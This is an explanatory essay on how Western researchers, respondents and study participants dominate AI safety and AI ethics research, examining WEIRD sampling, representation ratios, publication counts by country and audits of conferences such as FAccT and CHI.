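# Western Overrepresentation in AI Safety Research and Its Effect on the Field's Agenda

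## What a WEIRD sample is and what to compare it with

AI safety and AI ethics are research fields that study how artificial intelligence can cause harm and how to prevent it. Most of their researchers live in North America and Europe, as do most of the experts who answer their surveys and most of the people who take part in their studies. This could skew the findings and narrow the range of questions that researchers ask. Psychologists have worried about unrepresentative samples since the 1940s, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary and much of their argument.

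The Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment on fairness, shows what can go wrong with a WEIRD sample. One player receives a sum of real money and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. Each keeps their part if the second player accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer above zero, but players in industrialized countries, mostly students, often reject anything below about 30%, and the usual offer is 40% to 50%. In 2000 the theorists Nowak, Page and Sigmund built an evolutionary model of the game. When the model used the same rules as the experiments, it did not reproduce the students' behavior, but it did once players could learn how their partners had behaved in earlier rounds. The theorists concluded that humans have an evolved capacity for fairness that depends on reputation.

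Then researchers took the game to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and their partners accepted them, roughly as the model had predicted before anyone added reputation to it. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, point out that if all the data had come from the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, the theorists would have seen no need for reputation, so the choice of players had shaped the theory. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suspect that people in different places interpret the strange situation differently, and that their sense of fairness may not differ much. Even if that is right, the students' behavior was a poor guide to everyone else's.

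### The label and the 96%

In 2010, Henrich and his coauthors coined the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The concern was older than the term. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs, in *Psychology's Weird Problems*, quote a researcher who complained in 1946 that the science of human behavior was largely the science of college sophomores. The 2010 paper added a review of experiments that had compared populations directly, and the claim that the usual subjects are often outliers as well as a minority.

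The best-known figure on WEIRD samples is that about 96% of subjects in leading psychology journals came from North America, Europe, Australia and Israel, which together hold about 12% of humanity. It comes from the psychologist Arnett's count of journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, in which the United States alone supplied 68% of subjects. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs report that the American share fell to 62% when the count was repeated for 2014 to 2018. European countries took up most of the difference, while Asia, Africa and Latin America gained very little.

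A narrow sample misleads only where the trait being studied varies between societies, and many traits vary little. Henrich and colleagues list several, including the recognition of basic facial expressions and the rough estimation of quantities. They say researchers can tentatively generalize from one population if they have good evidence that the trait varies little, or if the sample sits near the middle of the human range, though their review suggests that WEIRD samples often don't.

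Claims that populations differ need checking too. The 2010 paper relied on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and which San foragers of the Kalahari reportedly did not see. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, call the idea that culture produces this illusion "almost certainly false". Animals also see it, as do people born blind whose sight was later restored. The old field data also conflict. In 1905 the anthropologist Rivers found the illusion stronger in two forest peoples of India than in the English.

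The largest direct test of how often WEIRD samples mislead is Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries. Only three of the 28 effects differed between the more and the less WEIRD countries. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), a group that includes all three inventors of the WEIRD label, argue in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that the project had little chance of finding more. Some 39% of its participants were in the United States, and the rest were recruited largely through universities, so the samples differed little in culture and the test had low statistical power. But when the group reanalyzed the data with other measures of culture, the conclusion barely changed. How often WEIRD samples mislead is still an open question, and anyone who wants to dismiss a particular finding because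 of its sample needs some reason to expect that finding to vary across cultures.

### Two fields and four groups

AI safety and AI ethics overlap in subject but developed separately. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the emergence of both fields to the mid-2010s. AI safety began with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and with the fear that a very capable system could threaten human existence. Its methods tend to be technical. Critics have said that its ties to effective altruism and related movements kept outsiders away, and it has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems. AI ethics came out of older work on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum as deployed systems did visible harm. It focuses on issues such as fairness, privacy and accountability, more often studies affected communities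 directly, and has its own conferences. A count of one field is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a count of "AI safety" is hard to interpret without a definition of the term's scope.

The word "sample" causes a similar confusion, because it can refer to four different groups of people:

- Researchers write the papers.
- Respondents answer expert surveys.
- Participants are the people whom researchers study.
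- Raters judge the outputs of AI systems, usually for pay, and developers use their judgments to train or test models.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the answers the raters prefer. Bo and colleagues observe that this method treats the human as a training signal and not as the subject of research. A count of study participants can miss raters entirely, even though their preferences influence the product.

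Any of these groups can be skewed while the others are not. For example, a laboratory in San Francisco with Western researchers could hire all its raters in Nairobi and Manila. In practice, the groups tend to be skewed in the same direction. In Arnett's count, 73% of first authors worked at American universities and 68% of subjects were American. Fixing one group leaves the others unchanged. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that psychology could recruit participants from everywhere and still rely on Western theories, methods and institutions. A similar problem would arise if the raters in Nairobi had to apply a definition of "harmful" that someone in San Francisco wrote.

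### The representation ratio

To say that a sample is skewed, one has to say what it ought to have looked like. The usual measure is the representation ratio:

representation ratio = (country's share of the sample) ÷ (country's share of the benchmark population)

A ratio of 1 means the country is represented in proportion to the benchmark. A ratio above 1 means it is overrepresented, a ratio below 1 means it is underrepresented, and 0 means nobody from there took part. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this ratio to audit an AI ethics conference, with the world's population as the benchmark. The formula also allows other benchmarks, and the choice can change whether a country counts as overrepresented or underrepresented.

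In a hypothetical survey of 200 AI researchers, 120 are from country A, 10 are from country B, and 70 are from the rest of the world. The three groups also have the following hypothetical shares of the world's population, of all AI researchers, and of all AI users.

| | Share of sample | Share of world population | Ratio | Share of AI researchers | Ratio | Share of AI users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
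| Country A | 60% | 5% | 12 | 60% | 1 | 20% | 3 |
| Country B | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 5% | 1 | 25% | 0.2 |
| Rest of world | 35% | 75% | 0.47 | 35% | 1 | 55% | 0.64 |

The sample of 200 people is perfectly proportionate to the population of all AI researchers but badly skewed relative to the world's population. A resident of A is 48 times as likely to be in it as a resident of B (12 divided by 0.25).

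A country's ratio against the world equals its ratio against AI researchers times the ratio of AI researchers against the world. For country A that is 1 × 12, so the two results are consistent. The survey team sampled the profession faithfully, and the whole factor of 12 comes from who gets to become an AI researcher. If it had been 3 × 4, recruiting for the survey would have caused part of the overrepresentation, and a better mailing list might have reduced that part, though it would not have changed who enters the profession.

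A ratio can also mislead on its own. A country with 0.1% of the world's people that supplies two of the 200 respondents scores 10, almost as high as country A, but those two respondents have practically no influence on the result. The raw numbers should therefore appear next to the ratio. They should count people or studies, because a list of countries can look far more balanced than the research is. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, a review of human–robot interaction research, lists 31 countries, of which 18 (58%) are Western, but those 18 hosted 203 (75%) of the 272 studies that gave a location.

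### Matching the benchmark to the question

A sample should be compared with the population that the conclusion is about. If a survey reports what AI researchers expect, its respondents should resemble AI researchers, and having few respondents from countries with few AI researchers is not a flaw. If a newspaper presents the same survey as humanity's view of AI, the right comparison is with the world's population, which the respondents do not come close to representing.

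Studies of how people behave with chatbots usually need a sample of AI users, or of one product's users. Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, illustrates the general rule for applied work with a program to stop teenagers smoking, which needs testing on a representative sample of the teenagers who will receive it. By the same logic, a safety filter that will operate in forty countries needs raters from those countries and does not need a sample that represents the whole world.

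Some research needs no population benchmark. Sherman argues that an experiment which tests a theory, or which sets out to show that an effect is possible, can use whoever is available. Biologists study cells in genetically identical mice for the same reason. Fifty students from one campus are enough to show that a chatbot *can* talk someone into a false belief, but not to estimate how many people it would persuade. But papers move from the first kind of claim to the second, often within a sentence, and Sherman admits to having done so many times. The proposed remedy is more careful wording, which would address many complaints about WEIRD samples but would not help a reader who needs to know how many people the chatbot would persuade.

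A comparison group is hardest to choose when the question is whether the people who set priorities for AI safety are a fair cross-section. One could compare them with all AI researchers, on the view that experts should decide, or with everyone who would suffer if AI went wrong, which for a global catastrophe means the world's population. The choice depends on who ought to have a say in those priorities. That is not a statistical question, and anyone who reports a ratio without addressing it has assumed an answer.

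### What is wrong with the label

Critics of the term WEIRD mostly accept that psychology's samples are too narrow. Their quarrel is with the word, and they have a point.

One limitation of the term "WEIRD" is that it doesn't distinguish among Western populations. An all-American sample and one spread evenly over twenty European countries are both entirely Western. In the expert survey by Bo and colleagues, 47.3% of respondents were in North America and 44.1% in Europe, and the term covers both groups. "The Weirdest People in the World?", which introduced the term, did compare Americans with other Westerners, and American students with other Americans, but it had little direct experimental evidence for the first comparison.

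The label also reduces five scales to a single yes or no. Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects that the world's population does not split neatly in two, and attempts to split it have produced some odd results. Many Labs 2 scored countries on each of the five letters, averaged the scores and divided the list at the mean. This put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden, but not Uruguay. A university in the United Arab Emirates with gold-plated pillars was counted as not rich. Septiandri and colleagues also note that Japan and South Korea meet every criterion except "Western".

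A graded measure avoids the worst of this problem. *Beyond Western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* offers a scale of cultural distance between societies. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues explain that the scale draws on answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Any population can serve as the zero point, so a researcher can measure distance from China as easily as from the United States. But the scale gives each country a single position, which leads to the most important objection for AI research.

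People within a country can differ greatly. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that more than 700 million adults have never been to school, and studies that recruit through universities or online work platforms are likely to miss nearly all of them, wherever the university is. *Well-being and Buen Vivir*, a study in Brazil, warns that its non-Indigenous participants, who were mainly urban and had all reached higher education, do not represent the country. Adding such a group to an American sample would raise the number of countries represented but might reveal little about how most Brazilians live. Migration can also make a country count understate diversity, since a researcher who grew up in Lagos and works in Toronto is counted as Canadian.

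These objections seriously weaken WEIRD as a scientific variable, and its inventors agree, saying they meant it to raise awareness. The objections apply much less to a plain count of where people live, which needs no theory of the West and no cut-off. A reader can compare "63% of the participants lived in the United States" with whatever population the claim is about, but can learn almost nothing from "The sample was WEIRD." Even the plain count reveals little about class or schooling, so a study used to draw conclusions about a whole country has to report those separately. Sherman points out that there are hundreds of human cultures and that testing one finding in all of them could take up most of a career, so in practice researchers have to decide which differences are likely to matter for their claim.

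## Counting where AI safety research is done and by whom

Estimates of who does AI safety research depend on what one counts. Among English-language articles on getting AI systems to work as intended, about 21% have an author at an American institution, 12% have one in China and 4% have one in India. Among people who work at organizations devoted to AI safety, about 4% are in China and apparently none are in India. Both counts are reasonable, but they cover largely different people.

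### Where the field ends

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO counts an article as AI safety research if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects once they are in use. This definition, which ETO calls "broad by design", includes alignment, explainability, bias, and robustness, meaning whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or malicious. A paper on helping a car's vision system cope with fog would qualify. Most policy research would not, and neither would a paper on how AI might eventually destabilize governments, because ETO requires a direct link to a deployed system. The definition therefore covers a good part of AI ethics but leaves out much of AI governance.

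Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defined safety much more narrowly, counting only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Discrimination and privacy went under ethics, and the fog paper would have gone under reliability. That left 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, or 3% of the total, though the share rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over those years. ETO's latest figures imply about 56,000 safety articles between 2019 and 2024. Much of that gap exists because ETO searches far more than ten conferences, but the two methods would still classify many individual papers differently.

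The boundary also affects which countries appear in the count. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias, a topic that ETO includes and Silva files under ethics. First authors in the United States wrote 48.7% of them. First authors in China wrote about 17% of the papers on bias in language models but just over 1% of those on general methods for measuring and reducing bias, where the American share was 58%. Treating those general methods as the core of the field would make China seem nearly absent from it.

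### Who gets credit for an article

According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts once for each country where at least one of its authors works. An article with nine authors in Beijing and one in Boston counts as one Chinese article and one American article. This method is simple, but it overstates the contribution of countries whose researchers often join other people's projects.

A fractional count divides credit for each paper among its contributors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts institutions this way, crediting companies with 255 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and universities with 438. Other counts include only first authors, who usually lead the work. The choice of method can reverse a ranking. In the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected, British researchers appeared on more papers than Chinese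 researchers did (79 to 60), but Chinese researchers were first authors more often (51 to 47).

ETO assigns authors to countries by where their employer is. In its own example, the articles of a professor from Chicago count for the United States while she works in Texas, and for Japan once she moves to Tokyo. ETO's wording is a bit loose, since its first report on AI safety refers to "American authors" and notes on its website mention "author nationality", although ETO did not check anyone's citizenship.

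Affiliation is the right measure of which institutions and governments influence the research, but it is a poor guide to where researchers grew up and could easily overstate the Western skew, because American universities and AI companies employ many immigrants. Papers don't record nationality, so a count by nationality would have to come from surveys or résumés.

### The American share

ETO has published three snapshots, each covering six years of articles. The first is in *The state of global AI safety research*, the second is in *Still a drop in the bucket*, and the third is the current version of ETO's website. "Top-cited" means the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

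| Years covered | Total articles | US, all articles | China, all articles | US, top-cited | China, top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

India had 4% of all articles in the latest snapshot, and its annual output grew by 1,481%, or nearly sixteenfold, between 2019 and 2024. It started from a very small base. India had 2,327 articles over the whole period, so at most about 140 can date from 2019. Few of the new articles have had much influence so far, and India has only 2% of the top-cited group. This is not because its articles are newer, since ETO selects the most-cited tenth separately for each year.

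The next table gives representation ratios relative to world population and to ETO's count of all AI research articles over the same years.

| | Share of AI safety articles | Share of world population | Ratio | Share of all AI articles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 4.2% | 5 | 14% | 1.5 |
| China | 12% | 17% | 0.7 | 25% | 0.5 |
| India | 4% | 18% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.4 |

The United States is overrepresented in AI safety research relative to its population mostly because it is overrepresented in AI research generally. It produces 3.3 times its proportionate share of AI research, and its greater interest in safety adds a further factor of 1.5. China also produces more than its proportionate share of AI research, but little of it is about safety. By ETO's counts, safety makes up 4.5% of American AI articles, 1.5% of Chinese ones and 1.2% of Indian ones.

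Language is also unlikely to explain China's low ratio of safety research to AI research. ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, which lowers China's counts for both safety and AI in general. This would distort the ratio only if Chinese safety researchers were more likely than other Chinese AI researchers to publish in Chinese. That is possible, especially for work aimed at Chinese regulators, but ETO has too few Chinese-language articles to check.

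### Did the American share really halve?

The recorded US share of AI safety research fell by almost half over two updates, even though four of the six years in the first snapshot are also in the third. There are good reasons to doubt that the actual share fell that much.

The most obvious problem is the number of American articles. They made up 30% of the 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, or about 13,500. The next snapshot replaces 2018 with 2024, and American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the number should have risen. Instead it fell by about 1,700, to 11,829, so the data must have changed.

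ETO rebuilt the database behind its figures before the third snapshot, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. It added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. It also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial index, and this removed about 7% of publications. ETO warned that some counts would fall as a result of the changes. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the rebuilt data. Losing 7% would account for roughly 900 of the missing American articles, and corrected affiliations could account for the rest.

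The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, came before that revision and needs another explanation. Between the first two snapshots, the total rose by about 15,000 articles. The published shares imply that the United States gained only about 1,500 of these, China 1,800 and Europe 2,400. The other 9,000 or more came from elsewhere or had no recorded country. A large part of them probably had no recorded country, since even India has only 2,327 articles in the whole of the latest snapshot.

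ETO includes articles with missing country data in the total, which lowers every country's share. The latest snapshot seems to have the same problem, because the ten leading countries add up to only 57% and every other country must have less than 2%. If missing data lowered all the shares, China's share may have risen even though the recorded figure stayed at 12%. ETO also warns that its data for the two most recent years may be substantially incomplete.

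The classifier is another source of error, though probably a smaller one. ETO's staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to train it to identify articles about safety. According to ETO's *Documentation*, about 73% of the articles it flagged in testing were about safety, and it found about 80% of all the safety articles in the test. People also disagree about which articles qualify. When other researchers relabeled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

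If the wrongly flagged articles are ordinary AI research, of which 14% is American, the American share of the real safety articles would be about 24% rather than 21%. The correction is modest, and similar errors presumably affected the earlier snapshots too. These errors could explain the fall in the American share only if the classifier had become much less accurate as the field moved on from the articles it was trained on.

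Still, some of the fall is probably real. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the American share of all AI articles at 18% for 2017–2022, and that share is now 14%. It fell by about a fifth, while the American share of safety articles fell by almost half. Both figures come from the same database, so a general revision can't explain the whole difference unless it affected safety articles much more than others.

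The growth rates are better evidence because they all come from the latest version of the data. Between 2019 and 2024, American safety output grew more slowly than that of any other top-ten country. Germany's grew 139% and China's 365%. The number of American articles per Chinese article must therefore have fallen by almost two-thirds. Gaps in the data for the most recent years could distort this figure, but they would have to affect American articles far more than Chinese ones to reverse the decline.

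ETO could settle the matter by applying its current classifier and affiliation data to every year since 2017 and reporting each country's yearly share of the articles whose country is known. If the American share still fell from about 40% to 20%, the decline would be real. Until then, the safest reading is that the United States leads by a margin that is shrinking at an unknown rate.

### People who do AI safety for a living

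Most people who wrote those 56,000 articles would not describe themselves as AI safety researchers, and the group who would is much smaller. In September 2025, the organizations on a public list of those focused on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff, compared with 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gives an estimate of a similar order, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

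These people are also concentrated in a few cities. The largest technical teams on the list include the UK AI Security Institute (50 people) and Google DeepMind's safety staff (30) in London, and Anthropic's safety staff (40), the testing organization METR (31) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29) in the San Francisco Bay Area. Only one of the 70 technical entries, a ten-person group at Peking University, is in China. Four Chinese policy organizations bring the country's total to 45 people, or about 4%. No organization on the list is based in India.

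The list counts one organization twice, and its staff numbers are estimates from websites. Its compiler searched for organizations with Google and an AI research tool, which tends to find groups that describe themselves in English as working on AI safety. Readers soon objected that the list missed Chinese institutes and many academics who do safety research without calling it that. The true Chinese share is therefore probably higher than 4%, but we can't estimate how much higher from the list.

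Demographic figures for this community are patchy, and the main survey of researchers is already dated. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers surveyed for the software company AE Studio. Most were under 30. A heading says the sample was 84% male, while the text says there were about nine men to each woman. Both can be right only if about 7% of respondents were neither or didn't answer. Almost all respondents came through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety community gathers, so the sample is mostly people who read that forum and had time for a questionnaire.

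Newer figures are available for trainees at MATS, a fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London for new AI safety researchers. MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years and reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. If that is right, they number around 350, a large part of a field of 1,100. The makeup of its intake is therefore a fair indication of what the field will look like in a few years.

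MATS (2026) analyzed its applicants to prepare for a new selection process. *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports gender figures for the four most recent cohorts. Among applicants who gave their gender, the share of women rose from 24% to 27%, 29% and then 31% in summer 2026. Among those who met the mentors' standard, the share was 30%, 21%, 31% and 28%. These figures show no clear trend, but a small one would be hard to see with only 47 to 107 people in each selected group.

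According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 35% of applicants to the ninth cohort had a bachelor's degree as their highest level of education, 36% had a master's, 28% had a doctorate and 2% had no college education. MATS also asks about race, but it cautions that most groups are too small to compare and that many answers are missing for the ninth cohort. The sources that give gender and education for this community therefore don't support any firm figure for its ethnic makeup.

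### Two different answers

There is only weak evidence that the small community is the core of the large one and writes its most important papers. About 2,300 papers at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026 met a definition of safety research about as narrow as Silva's, but only about 600 of them had a known link to a dedicated safety organization or funder. The proportion fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated organizations, so a headcount of those organizations misses them.

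Tsinghua University in Beijing is the most striking omission from the list of safety organizations. It has 588 AI safety articles in ETO's latest snapshot, second only to Carnegie Mellon University, and more top-cited ones than any other organization. METR and Redwood Research, a Berkeley group, are on the list, but neither is among ETO's ten most prolific organizations. Both have few staff, and a database of scholarly articles can easily miss reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of the dedicated community's output.

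The claim that AI safety is a Western field is close to true for people employed to prevent loss of control and other catastrophes, but exaggerated for everyone who publishes on making AI systems reliable. Neither count measures influence. A company choosing how to test a vision system may well rely on work from Tsinghua, while a government worried about loss of control is more likely to consult someone in London or Berkeley.

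## Measuring which countries the study participants come from

Researchers tend to study people who live near them. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) reviewed five years of papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. Of the papers whose participants' country could be identified, 81% had participants from a country where at least one author worked. A field with mostly Western authors will therefore tend to have mostly Western participants, but measuring how strong that tendency is requires counting the participants' countries.

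For AI, the most commonly cited count comes from *WEIRD FAccTs*, in which Septiandri and colleagues applied the same method to FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. They found that 84% of the papers they could analyze had only Western participants. That figure is reliable for those papers, but they make up less than a third of the conference's papers, and most of them used existing datasets instead of recruiting participants.

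### How the audit works

Septiandri and colleagues began with all 416 papers that FAccT published between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 226 used datasets, ranging from interviews to computer-generated records. The team dropped papers whose data had no people in it, such as photographs of dogs or handwritten digits. It also dropped papers that didn't give the number of people or make clear which country they came from. Amazon reviews, for example, have human authors, but the team couldn't tell where those authors lived. The team emailed the owners of 42 datasets to ask for missing information. Nineteen replied, but the country remained unknown for nine of those datasets. This left 128 papers, or 31% of the original 416.

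The team then recorded the country of the people in each paper's data. It classified countries as Western using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations, which is based on history, religion and language, and it counted every member of the European Union as Western. Turkey, Japan and Argentina are not Western under this classification. The team admits that Huntington's scheme oversimplifies. Using a different scheme would make little difference here, though, because most of the Western-only papers had only American participants, and any scheme would count the United States as Western.

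For the other four letters the team used national statistics:

- Educated: the average number of years that adults spent in school.
- Industrialized: gross domestic product per person.
- Rich: gross national income per person.
- Democratic: a score for political rights from Freedom House, an American non-profit.

These numbers describe the participants' countries rather than the participants themselves, so a homeless man in Boston would count as rich and a surgeon in Mumbai as poor.

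Of the 128 papers, 108 (84%) had only Western participants, 9 (7%) had only non-Western ones, and 11 (9%) had both. In 63% of the papers, all participants were in the United States, though they didn't necessarily all belong to the American majority. Septiandri and colleagues point out that papers using the big American datasets typically focus on particular groups, such as Black, Hispanic or Native American people.

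### The ratios for the United States and India

A paper with participants from three countries counts once for each of them, so the 128 papers produce 228 pairs of a paper and a country. The United States appears in 106 of these pairs and India in 8. Measured against the world's population, their representation ratios are:

United States: 46.49% ÷ 4.285% = 10.85

India: 3.51% ÷ 17.8% = 0.20

If countries appeared in proportion to their population, the United States would have about 10 of the 228 pairs and India about 41. Relative to population, the United States appears more than 50 times as often as India.

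Of the 128 papers, 106 (83%) included American participants. The American share of pairs is lower, at 46%, because a paper that covers many countries adds many pairs to the total.

### Counting people instead of papers

The American share rises from 46% to 93.6% if one counts people. Septiandri and colleagues counted about 17.8 million participants, of whom 16.6 million were in the United States.

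Most of these people never met a FAccT researcher, since 90 of the 128 papers relied entirely on public datasets. The most common ones are American. Adult, 1994 US census records that researchers use to predict who earns a high income, appears in 23 papers. COMPAS, records of criminal defendants in Florida, appears in 21. Some papers also used the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau.

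The team counted everyone in a dataset again each time another paper used it, to show how heavily the field relies on a few sources. The German credit dataset, for example, describes 1,000 people and appears in 13 papers, so it contributes 13,000 participants. That is more than four-fifths of Germany's total of 15,750.

The 93.6% therefore mostly reflects the size of a few American datasets and how often researchers reuse them, so it is a poor estimate of whom FAccT researchers study. Counting papers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The German credit dataset accounts for 13 of Germany's 20 papers, and if it counted only once, Germany's ratio would fall from 8.25 to about 3.5.

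Reusing a dataset does little harm when the goal is only to show that a method can work. But the Adult dataset records race and sex, not caste, so testing a method on it can't show whether the method would address the kinds of unfairness that matter most in India.

In the 35 papers that relied only on new interviews, surveys or workshops, participants were slightly less Western and more often local to the authors. The paper's abstract credits only researchers who collect their own data with adding diversity, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few papers, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

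### Why FAccT looks more Western but less rich

FAccT has a larger share of papers with only Western participants than CHI does. Yet it scores lower on the other four letters of WEIRD, which is strange because Western countries are mostly educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The mismatch comes mainly from how the audit calculates those four scores.

It uses the Kendall rank correlation. To get the score for "rich", one lists the countries in order of their representation ratio and again in order of income. Then one takes every possible pair of countries. A pair is concordant if the same country is higher on both lists, and discordant if the lists disagree. Leaving ties aside:

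rank correlation = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

A score of 1 means that richer countries always have higher ratios, 0 means that income and representation are unrelated, and −1 means that poorer countries always have higher ratios. Four of FAccT's countries are enough to show how the score works.

| | Ratio at FAccT | Papers | Rank by ratio | Rank by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
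| Guyana | 43.14 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 10.85 | 106 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 8.25 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| India | 0.20 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Guyana is above the United States and Germany on one list and below them on the other, which makes two discordant pairs. The other four pairs are concordant, so the score is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. Without Guyana, the score would be 1. Guyana has only one paper, but its population is so small that this gives it a very high ratio. By contrast, the number of papers with American participants could double to 212 without changing any country's rank or the score.

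FAccT's real scores are between 0.31 and 0.36, and CHI's are between 0.46 and 0.50. Septiandri and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because the conferences sampled different countries (50 at FAccT and 93 at CHI). The gap remained when they used only the countries that both had sampled. They found no clear cause, but the scores can't reflect how much FAccT depends on the United States, the most obvious difference between the conferences. The scores also leave out every country with no participants.

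The scores also depend on the choice of indicator. Gross domestic product and gross national income per person are nearly equal in most countries, so FAccT unsurprisingly scored 0.35 on both "industrialized" and "rich". *WEIRD ICWSM* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) later measured industrialization with an index of manufacturing performance instead, and FAccT's score for it dropped from 0.35 to 0.01 for the same papers. Readers can safely ignore these four scores and look at the counts of papers.

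### The same count in neighboring fields

Several other teams have audited fields that border on AI safety and ethics. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed studies that tested explanations of AI decisions on people. Hasegawa, Inoue and Akiyama (2024), in *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?*, reviewed research on how people deal with things like passwords and phishing. *WEIRD ICWSM* covers a conference on social media research, and *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* covers the main conference on human–robot interaction.

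| Field and years | Papers or studies examined | Country known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics (FAccT), 2018–2022 | 416 papers, some without human data | 128 | 84% of papers had only Western participants |
| Human–computer interaction (CHI), 2016–2020 | 2,768 papers | 1,076 | 76% of papers had only Western participants |
| Human–robot interaction, 2006–2022 | 827 studies | 259 | 75% of study locations were Western |
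| Explainable AI, 2012–2022 | 206 papers | 107 | 81% of papers had only WEIRD participants |
| Usable privacy and security, 2017–2021 | 715 papers | 485 | 79% of samples were Western |
| Social media research (ICWSM), 2018–2022 | 420 papers | 239 | 37% of papers had only Western data |

The skew is large nearly everywhere, but not all the percentages are comparable. For instance, usable security looks less Western than FAccT because Hasegawa and colleagues counted samples rather than papers, so a paper that recruits in both Canada and Kenya adds one Western and one non-Western sample. They also report that about 85% of papers had only Western samples, which is nearly the same share as at FAccT.

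The auditors sometimes mix up these units. Linxen and colleagues write that 46% of CHI's samples came from the United States, but their table lists 493 American samples out of 1,507, which is 33%. Dividing 493 by the 1,076 papers gives 46%. That figure is still useful because it can be compared with FAccT's 83%. By that measure, FAccT researchers are far more likely than CHI researchers to use American participants. *WEIRD ICWSM* compares the 27% of ICWSM papers that used only American data with 93.6% for FAccT, but the second number is a share of people rather than papers. The matching figure for FAccT is 63%.

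Social media research stands out in the table at only 37%, largely because of how the ICWSM team handled missing locations. For 181 of the 420 papers, the team couldn't find out where the users lived, so it assumed those users were spread across countries in the same way as the platform's users in general. A paper about unidentified Twitter users would therefore count as covering both Western and non-Western people, even if nearly all of them were American. If practically all 181 papers ended up in the mixed group, about 66% of the papers with a known country had only Western data. That is still lower than at CHI or FAccT, but by much less than the 37% suggests.

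The fields also appear to be moving in different directions. At CHI, the non-Western share of samples rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020, while the American share fell from 38% to 25%. Linxen and colleagues attribute this partly to growth in online studies and in research on technology in poorer countries. The conference's move to Glasgow in 2019 may also have contributed. In usable security, the non-Western share fell from 25% in 2017 to 21% in 2021.

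All of these counts stop in 2022 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published an update for FAccT or CHI. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) still cites the original figures for both. FAccT's current share could therefore be well above or below 84%.

### Papers that leave out the country

Many papers in these fields don't say where their participants live. Linxen and colleagues could identify the country for only 39% of CHI papers with human participants, including those where they inferred it from a phrase like "local university". In human–robot interaction, the figure was 31% for the location of the study and 9% for the nationality of the participants. Location and nationality can differ a lot, since many studies take place at universities with foreign students.

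The true shares are very uncertain because many papers don't report where their participants come from. In explainable AI, 87 of the 206 papers definitely had only WEIRD participants, 20 definitely did not, and 99 gave no information. The true share of WEIRD-only papers could be anywhere from 42% to 90%. For CHI, the same calculation gives a range of 30% to 91% for Western-only papers.

The true figures are probably in the upper part of these ranges. Hasegawa and colleagues argue that researchers who recruited outside the West would probably have mentioned it, because it is unusual. Linxen and colleagues likewise observe that authors rarely name the country when readers can assume it is the United States. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, the published percentages are too low. An auditor could test it by contacting researchers from a random sample of the papers that don't report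 a country.

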